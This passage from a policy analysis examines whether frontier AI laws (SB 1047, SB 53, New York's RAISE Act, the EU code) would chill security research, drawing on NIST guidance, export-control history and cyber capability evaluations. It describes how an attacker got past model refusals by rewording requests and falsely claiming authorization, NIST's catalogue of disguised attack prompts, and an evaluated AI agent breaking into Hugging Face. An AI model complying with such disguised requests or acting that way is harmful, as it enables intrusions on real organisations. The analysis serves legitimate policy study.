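| David Brauchler, NCC Group | Security consulting | A model's size does not track its risk, and spam is a more pressing danger than deaths |
| James White, CalypsoAI | AI security | The veto was right, but legislators should quickly pass laws that fit a company's size and impact |
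| Danny Manimbo, Schellman | Compliance audits | Outside audits and accountable executives are good ideas, and legislators can now refine the bill |
| Melissa Ruzzi, AppOmni | Security for cloud software | Big developers already take care, but laws are needed to bind the rest |
| Jim Liddle, Nasuni | Data storage | The bill looked too far ahead and neglected bias and privacy |
| Manasi Vartak, Cloudera | Data management | Governments should first invest in research on AI safety |
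| Jisha Dymond, OneTrust | Privacy and compliance software | Other laws are coming, and federal regulators are already acting |

Nobody in this group predicted that the bill would make models less useful to defenders. Despite the headline, Manimbo and Ruzzi did not praise the veto in the remarks SC Media printed. Several speakers had commercial interests in the issue. A law requiring outside audits would bring work to a company like Schellman, and CalypsoAI sells AI security.

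Brauchler, who works for a security consultancy, made the most technical criticism. He argued that small, specialised models might do more harm than large general ones. A legislator who took that seriously would regulate models by what they can do, and might end up covering small models built to find software flaws, which security testers would like to keep.

A news story is a limited sample because the reporters chose whom to call, and someone asked about a veto will talk about whatever the governor put in his letter. Newsom's letter was about expensive models and a false sense of security, and Brauchler and others echoed it.

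### Security arguments on SB 53 and the RAISE Act

By September 2025, when SB 53 reached its last committee hearing, opposition had shrunk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed five opponents and four others that would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. All nine represented businesses. The list again included no security-research body, and HackerOne, Rapid7, Trail of Bits, the Hacking Policy Council and the Cybersecurity Coalition appeared on neither side. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments.

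The opponents' one real security argument was about secrecy. The Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet jointly objected to a rule requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Such a summary might describe which systems an unreleased model can break into, information that criminals or foreign governments would want. The groups wrote that without "ironclad safeguards", the rule "could unintentionally make us less safe".

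That worry is reasonable, and security researchers would recognise it, because they usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public so that attackers do not learn of it first. The three associations quoted California's expert working group on AI in support of the same principle. But the bill already contained several of the safeguards they wanted. It exempted the summaries from public records requests, required the state to restrict access to staff who needed it, and let companies remove sensitive security details from anything they published. The associations wanted companies to be able to remove such details without justifying it, but none of these objections concerned whether models would help defenders.

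Other companies argued about the overall burden of regulation. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that OpenAI warned legislators they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is California's environmental review law, which critics blame for long court fights over new building. Anthropic supported SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure and dropped the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the bill, because it already published a safety framework and the bill would require its competitors to do the same.

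An earlier version of SB 53 protected both employees and contractors who reported serious dangers or broken rules at an AI company, but legislators amended the bill to remove contractors. The committee said that red-teamers, people who attack a model to expose its weaknesses, would lose protection if they worked for an outside company. For example, if a developer skipped the cyber tests promised in its published framework, the Act would protect an employee responsible for assessing those risks who told the Attorney General, but not a freelance tester who did the same. According to the committee, legislators made the amendments as a whole "to address opposition concerns".

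The committee also treated AI's ability to find software flaws only as a danger. It correctly explained that models can find and exploit vulnerabilities by themselves, which makes attacks easier for less skilled people, but its section on cyberattacks leaves out the use of the same ability in defence.

Albergotti points to a Wall Street Journal report that cybersecurity experts were concerned that month about a Republican effort in Congress to block state AI laws, because states hold sensitive data and face growing attacks that use AI. Their concern counts against any claim that the security profession as a whole wanted states to stay out of AI, though it isn't an endorsement of SB 53's cyber clause.

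The RAISE Act is the hardest to assess because much of the important drafting came after the legislature had voted. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) explains that Governor Hochul's amendments moved the Act closer to SB 53. In doing so, they dropped the link to criminal law that had favoured authorized testers. That gave security groups good reason to object, but no public submission from one has surfaced, on either this change or the earlier text. This is only weak evidence that none objected, because letters to a governor or a bill's sponsor often stay private, and outsiders probably saw little of the new wording until the governor and legislature had agreed on it.

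### HackerOne and the European code

HackerOne, a security company, sent comments to the independent experts who were writing the EU's code of practice. Organisations use its service to receive reports of flaws in their systems, and often pay for those reports. *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, by Booth and Woolslayer of HackerOne's policy staff, says the company wanted red teaming of AI models, formal channels for outsiders to report flaws, and bug bounties, which are payments to people who find flaws.

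HackerOne was pleased with the outcome. Booth and Woolslayer write that the final text reflects many of the company's recommendations, and they call strong security practices of this kind "essential—not optional". They do not complain about the code's cyber offence entry or the risk that developers will refuse requests from defenders. Their post is a short summary, though, and the full comments may have covered more issues.

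HackerOne sells what it asked for. Its staff name Anthropic as a red-teaming customer, and they end by inviting AI companies to contact them for help with the code. Developers are more likely to buy its services if they have to show that they test their models thoroughly. The advice still has merit, because outside testers catch flaws that a developer's own staff miss, and they deserve a safe way to report them. But HackerOne's commercial interest helps explain why it concentrated on researchers who test AI models and said less about researchers who use the models to test other systems.

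### How widely anyone raised the chilling objection

The Hacking Policy Council was the organisation most likely to warn drafters that defenders could lose help. One of its stated goals is to "prevent new legal restrictions on security research, pentesting, AI red teaming", and its advisory committee includes people from HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Intigriti, Trend Micro, Intel and Microsoft. The council's published list of its work from 2023 to October 2026 includes no filing on SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act or the European code.

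The council filed comments on other security measures in those years. In August 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, it commented on a British code of practice for AI security. It also wrote to New York's health department about security rules for hospitals and, on 15 September 2025, for public water systems. By then New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, but the governor had not yet signed it.

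Two of the council's filings were much closer to the subject. On 9 September 2024, three weeks before Newsom's veto, the council commented on NIST's draft guidance about the misuse of advanced AI models. A month later it commented on a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of such models to report to the Commerce Department. The council's list gives only the titles of its comments, so it is unclear whether they influenced NIST's next draft, which acknowledged that defensive and malicious uses are hard to tell apart.

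The most likely reason the council and others did not take up the state bills is that the bills placed no duties on researchers. An organisation that scans new legislation for threats to hackers could read SB 1047, find no new offence and take no further action. NIST's guidance was also a more natural place to raise the problem, because it dealt directly with refusals and filters.

In 2024, testers were also not using any tools that SB 1047 would have covered. According to the Assembly committee, the bill would at first have applied only to models trained with about ten times as much computing power as any existing model. The council's makeup may also have mattered. It speaks for researchers, but its advisory committee includes Microsoft, which has an interest in developers' duties and which Anthropic counts among the frontier labs in its letter on SB 53. All of this is guesswork, since nobody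 at the council has publicly explained the choice.

The objection that these laws would chill security research came later in its present form. In August 2026, when the Californian and New York texts were already law, disclose.io set it out in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. On the public record, no security organisation raised the objection with the drafters of SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act or the European code while they could still change the wording. An open letter of June 2026 was about an order against two Anthropic models, not any of these four texts.

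The objection may still be right, since researchers had little reason to complain about refusals before the models became useful to them. But as far as the record shows, nobody asked legislators for an exception for authorized testing, so it would be wrong to say they heard the security community's warning and ignored it.

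## The case that cyber provisions will hinder defenders

The fullest statement of the objection, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, concedes that no authorized test comes near the threshold of a billion dollars of damage or fifty casualties. It argues that the threshold protects testers very little in practice, because "compliance does not operate at the threshold". A developer must assess its model's skills before any harm occurs, and testers use many of the same skills every day.

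### From the statute to a refused request

The argument has five steps. disclose.io takes the first four from the statutes or NIST's draft guidance and labels the last an inference.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The law lists cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks that a large developer must plan for | Statutory text |
| The developer's safety framework must therefore track offensive cyber capability | Statutory text, read broadly |
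| The developer must apply mitigations to the risks it tracks | Statutory text, which leaves the choice of mitigations to the developer |
| Those mitigations cannot tell a tester from an attacker | NIST's draft guidance, which is voluntary |
| The law therefore leads developers to refuse more legitimate requests than they already do | Inference |

The second step of the argument is weaker than disclose.io suggests. California's cyber clause covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human involvement. A developer could therefore measure how well its model attacks a network unaided, restrict long unattended runs, and keep answering testers who ask for a proof of concept. Few developers would find it easy to maintain that distinction, though, because a model that can write a working exploit for a person can often use one by itself. The step is better supported under Michigan's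 bill, which covers any assistance from a model, and under the European code, which names automated vulnerability discovery.

The laws did not create the filters, since developers were already refusing offensive requests. disclose.io claims only that the laws give a developer's lawyers and directors a reason never to loosen them. It doesn't explain how, but SB 53 requires developers to justify changes to their frameworks and New York fines them for breaking one, which could discourage them from loosening the filters.

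Suppose a company promises in its framework that its model will refuse to write exploits for unpublished flaws, then finds that the rule mostly blocks hospital security staff. To drop the rule, the company has to explain publicly why its model should help more people who ask for exploits. Keeping the rule carries no risk under these statutes, because none of them penalises refusals of legitimate requests. A careful company would avoid the problem by describing its safeguards in general terms, as its lawyers would probably recommend.

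disclose.io's main example is an incident from July 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's incident responders first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked them, so they ran an open-weight model on their own machines instead. disclose.io says this happened before most of the state measures existed, but SB 53 had by then been in force for six months. The incident is good evidence that safeguards can stop defenders in an emergency. It is no evidence either way on whether the law made those safeguards stricter.

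LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that existing state laws clearly cover even an intrusion of this kind. It thinks the hardest condition to meet would be that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", because the attack caused limited financial harm and injured nobody. If developers' lawyers agree, these statutes will put less pressure on developers than disclose.io expects. Developers would still have to assess their models' capabilities before release, whether or not a break-in counted as an incident.

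### What NIST's draft says about testers and attackers

The fourth step relies on the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of NIST AI 800-1. According to its appendix on cyber misuse, an attacker can disguise a request for a phishing message as one for an "outreach email," or pose as a programmer who wants to repair the code he plans to attack. He can also ask for several harmless-looking commands one at a time and combine them into an attack.

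The draft warns that developers "may not be able to fully prevent compliance" with such requests without also blocking some benign ones, and it leaves developers to decide how much to block. Refusing every request for an exploit stops all the testers along with the disguised attackers. A developer can serve the testers by refusing only openly malicious requests, but some attackers will then get through. The draft says that refusing openly malicious tasks may still be important, and that developers may need to combine refusals with other measures.

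One such measure is to require user accounts and monitor users' behavior over time. This can distinguish someone who probes forty unrelated companies in a week from someone who tests the same hospital every night, but a consultant with forty clients looks much like the first person. The draft acknowledges that monitoring can have the same problem as refusals, and suggests that public information and reporting channels might supply some of the missing context.

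The developer can also release a model in stages, so that verified organisations can use it to find and fix flaws before anyone else can use it to exploit them. The draft tells developers to be realistic about this head start, because organisations are slow to install patches and many old systems can no longer receive them. disclose.io adds that monitoring and staged release most burden independent researchers, who have no institution to vouch for them and whose requests look suspicious.

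A different approach is to alter the model's output for every user so that it is less useful to attackers. The draft's example is a visible mark on an AI-generated video of a real person, which makes the video less useful for impersonation. An equivalent for exploit code is hard to imagine, because defenders need a working proof of concept.

The draft's method for estimating risk also matters to defenders. Under this method, developers estimate how much a capability adds to the harm attackers already cause. In the draft's worked example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. The attacker can then do the same work in 80% of the time, which leaves room for 25% more attacks (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If only the number of attacks changed, the added risk would be a quarter of the existing harm.

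The example omits that a tester would save just as much time. A developer that measured risk this way could show that a time-saving feature was dangerous without considering how many flaws it helped defenders fix. Elsewhere the draft acknowledges the problem and says that researchers need to study whether defensive uses can counteract offensive ones.

NIST (2025) took comments on this draft until 15 March 2025. According to disclose.io, NIST had published neither the next draft nor a final version by 24 August 2026. The main official statement on the problem therefore predates the capable models that made defenders care about refusals. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes it, so a developer can ignore it without breaking either law.

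### Attackers and open-weight models

Critics often add that strict safeguards burden defenders more than attackers, because attackers can switch to open-weight models. Uren (2026), who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, makes a similar argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He maintains that straightforward hacking no longer requires a frontier model and that users can easily remove an open model's safeguards. He thinks governments should worry less about mandating strong guardrails and more about improving security.

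Uren's main example, from a report by OALABS Research, is an attacker who used closed models rather than open ones. A young man in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with help from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He told them he was working on an authorized test. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine policy violations and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively, repeated that he had permission, and got what he wanted.

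This case supports Uren's view that safeguards do little to stop a determined liar. It fits disclose.io's argument less well, because disclose.io expects developers to resolve ambiguous requests against the user, and these two models mostly resolved them in the user's favour, which benefited a criminal. Both models are now old for the field, and later models may behave differently. The case also suggests why a developer might tighten its safeguards without any law, to keep its product out of reports like this one.

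*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

AISI's first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does, with five attempts at each. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as closed models released four months earlier. The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step path through them, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far through it as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

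Open models are also cheaper for attackers to use. One long run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker who expects most attempts to fail may prefer about seventy runs with it to one run with Opus 4.5 for the same money. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

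A stronger open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed within weeks. AISI and the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the institute that wrote NIST's draft, tested it together in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. Moonshot later released the model's parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

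On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, and the evaluators gave the model its initial access. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

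Kimi K3 did much worse on hard targets. The evaluators gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code, whereas the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The premise seems right about ordinary crime. An attacker doesn't need a frontier model to break into a poorly maintained small business, and refusing to help a tester check the same business protects very little. The premise is much weaker for attacks on well-defended software, where closed models can do things that open ones can't.

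However, the agencies tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures more capability than a member of the public can get from them. For attackers and independent testers without special access, the practical advantage of a closed model is smaller than these scores imply.

The usual reply is that even a lag of a few months is useful. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open models would match the closed models of April 2026 between August and November. AISI cautions against assuming this, because the April models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were among the largest jumps it had seen, and open developers might not repeat them on the same schedule.

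The reply depends on defenders using those months. AISI refers to defenders "with access to the most capable closed systems", so the delay does little for a defender whose requests the closed model refuses. It also does little for a hospital that needs half a year to replace a vulnerable server. The lag is therefore a good reason to keep the strongest capabilities away from attackers, but it also strengthens the case for giving defenders those capabilities first, as verified access programmes try to do.

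Defenders can also switch to open models, as Hugging Face's responders did. They then have to run the model themselves and accept weaker performance on difficult tasks, but nobody can withdraw the model during an investigation, and sensitive records stay on their own systems. This option weakens the claim that safeguards leave defenders with no AI help at all, but it helps a large company with its own machines more than a lone researcher with a laptop.

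### The 2013 controls on "intrusion software"

Many security people already distrust technical definitions because of an earlier dispute over export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on which weapons and dual-use technologies to place under export controls. In December 2013, its 41 members added tools for "intrusion software" to the controlled items, after evidence that authoritarian governments were using American and European technology to commit human rights abuses.

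The members defined intrusion software partly by what it does. One part of the definition covers a "modification of the standard execution path" of a program that lets the program run instructions from outside, which many exploits do. In the earlier example of a program with room for 64 characters, a tester might refine the 300-character name so that the program runs a harmless command instead of crashing. This would make the proof of concept more convincing, but also bring it much closer to the definition.

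The controls mainly covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology needed to develop it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence to export these items to any country except Canada. The proposal expressly included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The bureau would normally have refused licences for products with zero-day capabilities, meaning exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker.

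The bureau asked the public whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research. Randy Wheeler, who directed the bureau's Information Technology Control Division, tried to reassure researchers on a conference call that Threatpost reported. She said the rule would not control finding, studying and testing a vulnerability, but would control developing and testing an exploit. Since a proof of concept is a small exploit, researchers would have been free to find a flaw, but the usual way of confirming it would have been controlled. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, the control on development technology would have covered many proofs of concept.

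Unlike in the dispute over SB 1047 and SB 53, working researchers objected directly. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that the rule was overbroad and vague and would affect his own work. Lemos (2015) reported in *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* that Cisco predicted "significant unintended consequences" and that Google, Symantec and FireEye also criticised the proposal. The companies had sales to protect, but their complaint was largely the same as the researchers'.

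The most useful evidence from this period is the case of Grant Wilcox, a student at the University of Northumbria. EFF's *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2015) describes how the university's ethics board censored his dissertation because it thought the work might fall within the Wassenaar definitions. EFF believed the controls did not require this. The censorship happened even though Britain's rules, according to a separate EFF article (2015), were narrower than the American proposal and did not affect vulnerability reporting.

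Wilcox's case closely resembles what disclose.io fears from AI developers. An institution could not tell whether the law applied to a researcher's work and restricted him more than the law required. EFF calls the case one example among many but describes no others, and a single dissertation cannot show how common such decisions were. The American proposal never took effect, so most of its critics' predictions of harm were never tested.

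The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal in 2015 after the objections. According to Lawfare, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said in March 2016 that the United States would try to get the intrusion software controls removed from the international list. The members kept the controls but agreed on exemptions in December 2017. CyberScoop reported that researchers working on vulnerability disclosure and incident response would no longer need a licence to share their tools abroad.

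Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who worked on the new wording, said in The Hill that the negotiators wanted to avoid disrupting internet defences. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the change and quoted her statement that "specific cross-border sharing activities" were exempt from the controls. The United States put the controls into effect later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) included a licence exception that allows exports of these items to most destinations.

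This history supports the objectors on two points. A definition aimed at spies and criminals can also cover ordinary security work, and correcting it can take years. The exemptions took four years, and an American rule took almost eight. But the export controls applied directly to anyone who sent a covered tool abroad, including researchers, and violating the American regulations could carry criminal penalties. The frontier AI laws put no such duty on researchers.

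Someone who sends exploit code to a foreign software company knows whether they are doing so to report a flaw, so an exemption for disclosure lets them go ahead. An AI provider asked for the same code has only the user's account of the purpose, so an exemption with the same wording would leave it much less certain of what it may safely do.

### The Budapest Convention's exception for testing

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, dealt with hacking tools more carefully from the start. Article 6 tells member countries to criminalise making, selling or distributing devices and programs designed mainly for hacking offences, if the person intends them for use in such an offence. Its second paragraph rules out criminal liability where the purpose is not to commit an offence, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

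A penetration tester who writes an exploit under a contract therefore does not commit this offence, even if the exploit is identical to a criminal's. The drafters accepted that the tool alone cannot show whether someone has committed the offence, so they made it depend on intent and purpose. Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which requires access without authorization, follows a similar principle. California and New York could have used the convention as a model when they wrote their laws.

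But a court applying the convention judges conduct after it has happened, and can examine contracts, question witnesses and read messages. The prosecutor also has to prove a criminal purpose. An AI developer has to decide within seconds, before anything has happened, on the word of someone it may never have dealt with. The convention is a good precedent for defining the harm but offers little guidance on what to do with an unverified request.

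### Whether the proposed remedies would change a developer's decision

disclose.io asks for three changes. Drafters would copy Connecticut's authorization requirement into their own definitions of a cyberattack. Each law would also state that it does not require developers "to restrict, refuse or monitor" good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. And developers would publish policies explaining how researchers can get access. All three have to deal with the fact that a tester with a signed contract and the attacker in Addis Ababa can send the same message.

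Adding authorization to the definition would change what the developer has to plan for, but probably not how its model responds to requests to test a network. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who ask a model to test a hospital's network have the hospital's permission. Connecticut's definition excludes those 95 tests from the risk the developer must plan for. The developer still has to plan for the other five, and it can't tell which five. If it was refusing all 100 requests before, the definition alone gives it little reason to stop.

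The definition is more useful once someone can check the facts. If an authorized test crashes a server, the developer can obtain the contract and show an auditor that no cyberattack took place. The definition also makes clear that the law targets unauthorized access, not exploit code as such, which could persuade a developer to spend money on checking permission instead of on broader refusals. These are good reasons to adopt the wording, and legislators would give up almost nothing by doing so, since the law would still cover a criminal who breaks in without permission.

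The proposed sentence about good-faith research would have its effect earlier, when a company writes or reviews its safety framework. disclose.io admits that the laws do not require developers to restrict research, so the sentence would not change anyone's legal duties. It is meant to give the company's lawyer something to cite when an auditor asks why the model answers requests that look like attacks. Lawyers pay attention to such sentences, and this one might well sway a close decision about whether the model should explain exploits or write proofs of concept.

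However, the sentence protects research only on systems "the user is authorized to test", and the developer does not know whether the user has that authorization. If the developer helps someone who lied about having permission, the sentence does not address whether the developer acted reasonably. It also would not protect the developer from a lawsuit by the victim, as disclose.io acknowledges. It would not clearly help a developer in New York that promised in its own framework to refuse such requests, because the penalty there is for breaking that promise.

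A stronger clause would protect a developer that took reasonable steps to check a user's permission and was deceived anyway. This would address the risk that gives developers a reason to refuse requests, and it would encourage them to check. disclose.io does not propose such a clause, and legislators might hesitate because they would have to define a reasonable check. Asking users to tick a box would not be enough, because the attacker in Addis Ababa would have ticked it.

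Published access policies are the most likely of the three to change what a model does, because they give the developer new information. A policy could specify what evidence a researcher must provide, who reviews it, how long the review takes, and how to appeal. disclose.io notes that NIST's draft already recommends "support and accommodations for vetted external researchers". That recommendation concerns people who study the safety of the model itself, so developers would have to extend it to people who use the model to test other systems.

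The evidence developers ask for should depend on the kind of work. A penetration tester could send a signed scope, or prove control of a website by placing a file on it that the developer chooses. A vulnerability researcher who studies a copy of a program on her own computer has no client and no scope to show, so a record of flaws she has found and responsibly reported would be better evidence. disclose.io wants developers to define "vetted" so that someone without an institution can qualify, and requiring a company letterhead would exclude many such people.

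A developer can learn from vetting who someone is and what they have done before, but not whether their current target is within scope. Someone who steals an approved account gets the same access as its owner. Checking applications also costs money, and none of the statutes requires developers to spend it, so a developer that would rather refuse can keep refusing. In the meantime, disclose.io advises reading the cyber section of each published framework and asking the developer to add authorized research if the section doesn't mention it.

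## The case that the provisions leave ordinary security work alone

The sponsors of these laws were mostly answering investors, members of Congress and reporters, but their arguments also apply to security testers. They argued that the duties fall on a few very large developers, that the harms in question are enormous, that nobody becomes liable merely for using a model, and that developers had already promised to do much of what the laws require. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, made the last point on a Lawfare podcast, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024). He described SB 1047 as a request for the largest labs "to simply do what they have committed to doing", which was to test their models for safety.

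### Who has duties and who can be sued

In July 2024 Wiener wrote to the startup investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that SB 1047 covered "only large labs, not startups", because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. His letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), also rejected Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Under the bill, developers could face criminal charges only for perjury, which requires a deliberate lie under oath.

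The later laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are even narrower than SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that they put obligations only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have put them on auditors and companies that rent out computing power. The rental companies would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A tester who rents a server to run a scanner would need far less.

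SB 1047 also would not have covered a researcher who retrained an open model on exploit code. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, explained that whoever retrained an open model would become responsible for it only if the retraining cost more than $10 million (Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*). Below that amount, the original developer would remain responsible.

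This protected the researcher by leaving the developer with a difficult job. In June 2024, when the bill set the cutoff in computing power, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) questioned whether a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others had retrained. It cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 new examples. The committee estimated these at about 200,000 tokens, which would be one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. A developer responsible for changes that small has a reason to make its models hard to retrain, even for researchers who would break no rule by retraining them.

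Wiener also told the investors that only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The committee's summary of the June text was somewhat broader, with some remedies available when there was an imminent threat to public safety. Under both accounts, penalties would fall on the developer, not the tester. They could reach 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for any later one. For a model that cost $100 million, a first violation could cost $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

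*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, said SB 53 would create no "new liability for harms caused by AI systems". The state can fine a developer for violating the law, but the law gives the victim of an attack no new right to sue.

These arguments address the fear that a tester could face penalties, but they do not show that the tester's tools will stay the same. Some critics had told Wiener to regulate harmful uses and leave the models alone. He told Frazier that California should regulate both, and that if developers could reasonably design a model to "reduce the risk that the model will shut down the grid", they should. But a power company's testers need a model that understands how someone might shut down the grid. SB 1047 left developers to work out how to stop attackers from using a model this way without also blocking testers.

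Under the June text's one rule about access, a developer that sold access to a covered model had to publish its prices and could not discriminate unlawfully among customers. But the rule was subject to the developer's terms of service, so a company could still have banned requests for exploits.

### What developers did before the laws

Wiener repeatedly noted that the big labs had already made safety commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He argued in an August 2024 letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the public should not have to rely on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments". His office later said that SB 53 turned such commitments into law.

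He described commitments to test models and reduce the risks, not to refuse any particular cyber request. These commitments support the claim that the laws required little new work, but they do not show which requests from testers developers would refuse. The concession by disclose.io that developers were refusing offensive requests before legislators drafted these bills is better evidence.

Anthropic was also policing hacking before SB 53 took effect. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats there, told California legislators in August 2026 that her team had investigated a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025, more than three months before the law's first duties began. The group had used the company's model against about 30 organisations, and the model had done 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic shut the operation down and notified the victims, according to the transcript in CalMatters'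 *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

Ordinary liability law gave developers another reason for caution. Wiener told the investors that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, regardless of SB 1047. He meant to calm startups, but this may be the supporters' best argument about testers. A company lawyer worried about exploit code reaching a criminal had the same worry before these laws, and would still have it if California repealed SB 53.

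The argument has a gap, because a victim has to prove in court that the developer caused the harm, while New York can penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework even if no harm results. A lawyer could reasonably regard the penalty as an additional risk that is much easier to avoid.

### Evidence that the danger is real

Supporters of SB 1047 had weak evidence about hacking risks in 2024. Wiener told Lofgren that the bill addressed "very tangible risks", including cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system. Gandhi cited a study in which researchers had modified GPT-4 into a system with "rudimentary web-hacking capabilities". Those capabilities were far from enough to cause half a billion dollars of damage, and Lofgren and other critics could fairly call the larger danger hypothetical.

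The evidence is much stronger now. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared people and AI agents on the same hacking exercises. In an earlier RAND study, novices and more technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity, had up to eight hours and could ask the leading chatbots of August 2025 for help. The help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder exercises.

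The researchers then gave the exercises to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each exercise in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

| | People with chatbots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
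| AI used | Leading chatbots of August 2025 | Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Human role | Did the exercises, with AI help | Gave simple instructions and dealt with stuck processes |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour for each exercise |
| Result on the harder exercises | Almost no successes | Solved all of them |

RAND changed both the models and the way people used them, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. One agent also saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. Nobody was trying to detect the intruder or shut it out of the targets. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that testing only attacks leaves out whatever AI does for defenders.

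Still, the change is large, and it matters for SB 53's cyber clause, which applies only when nobody meaningfully supervises the model. Few attacks could have met that condition when people had to do most of the hacking themselves. A novice who types one instruction and restarts a stuck process may not be meaningfully supervising the model, so the clause could now cover some attacks by novices.

Joint tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart support the same conclusion. The two most reliable closed models completed the simulated network attack more than half the time, though again without active defenders. RAND reads the British institute's earlier report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a sign that models may soon master such networks. If so, the tests will no longer show how much better each new model is, and evaluators will need to add active defenders.

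Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. At the August hearing, Guru said that intruders broke into roughly 30 Minnesota water systems one night in late July, and that nobody knew of any use of AI in those attacks. Dr Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also discussing the attacks on water systems, testified that an industry report had described an adversary using frontier models to scout and plan attacks on industrial controls. The witnesses did not resolve the difference. Guru mainly argued that these were ordinary attacks on equipment anyone could reach from the internet, and that better passwords and a firewall might have prevented them.

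A few supporters of the laws have worked in security. Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, endorsed SB 53 in a personal capacity because it would produce public information that "helps surface signs of threats". Wiener's office quoted her endorsement. Wiener also quoted Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, in his letter to Lofgren, but her remark was about private companies controlling AI in general and did not mention SB 1047.

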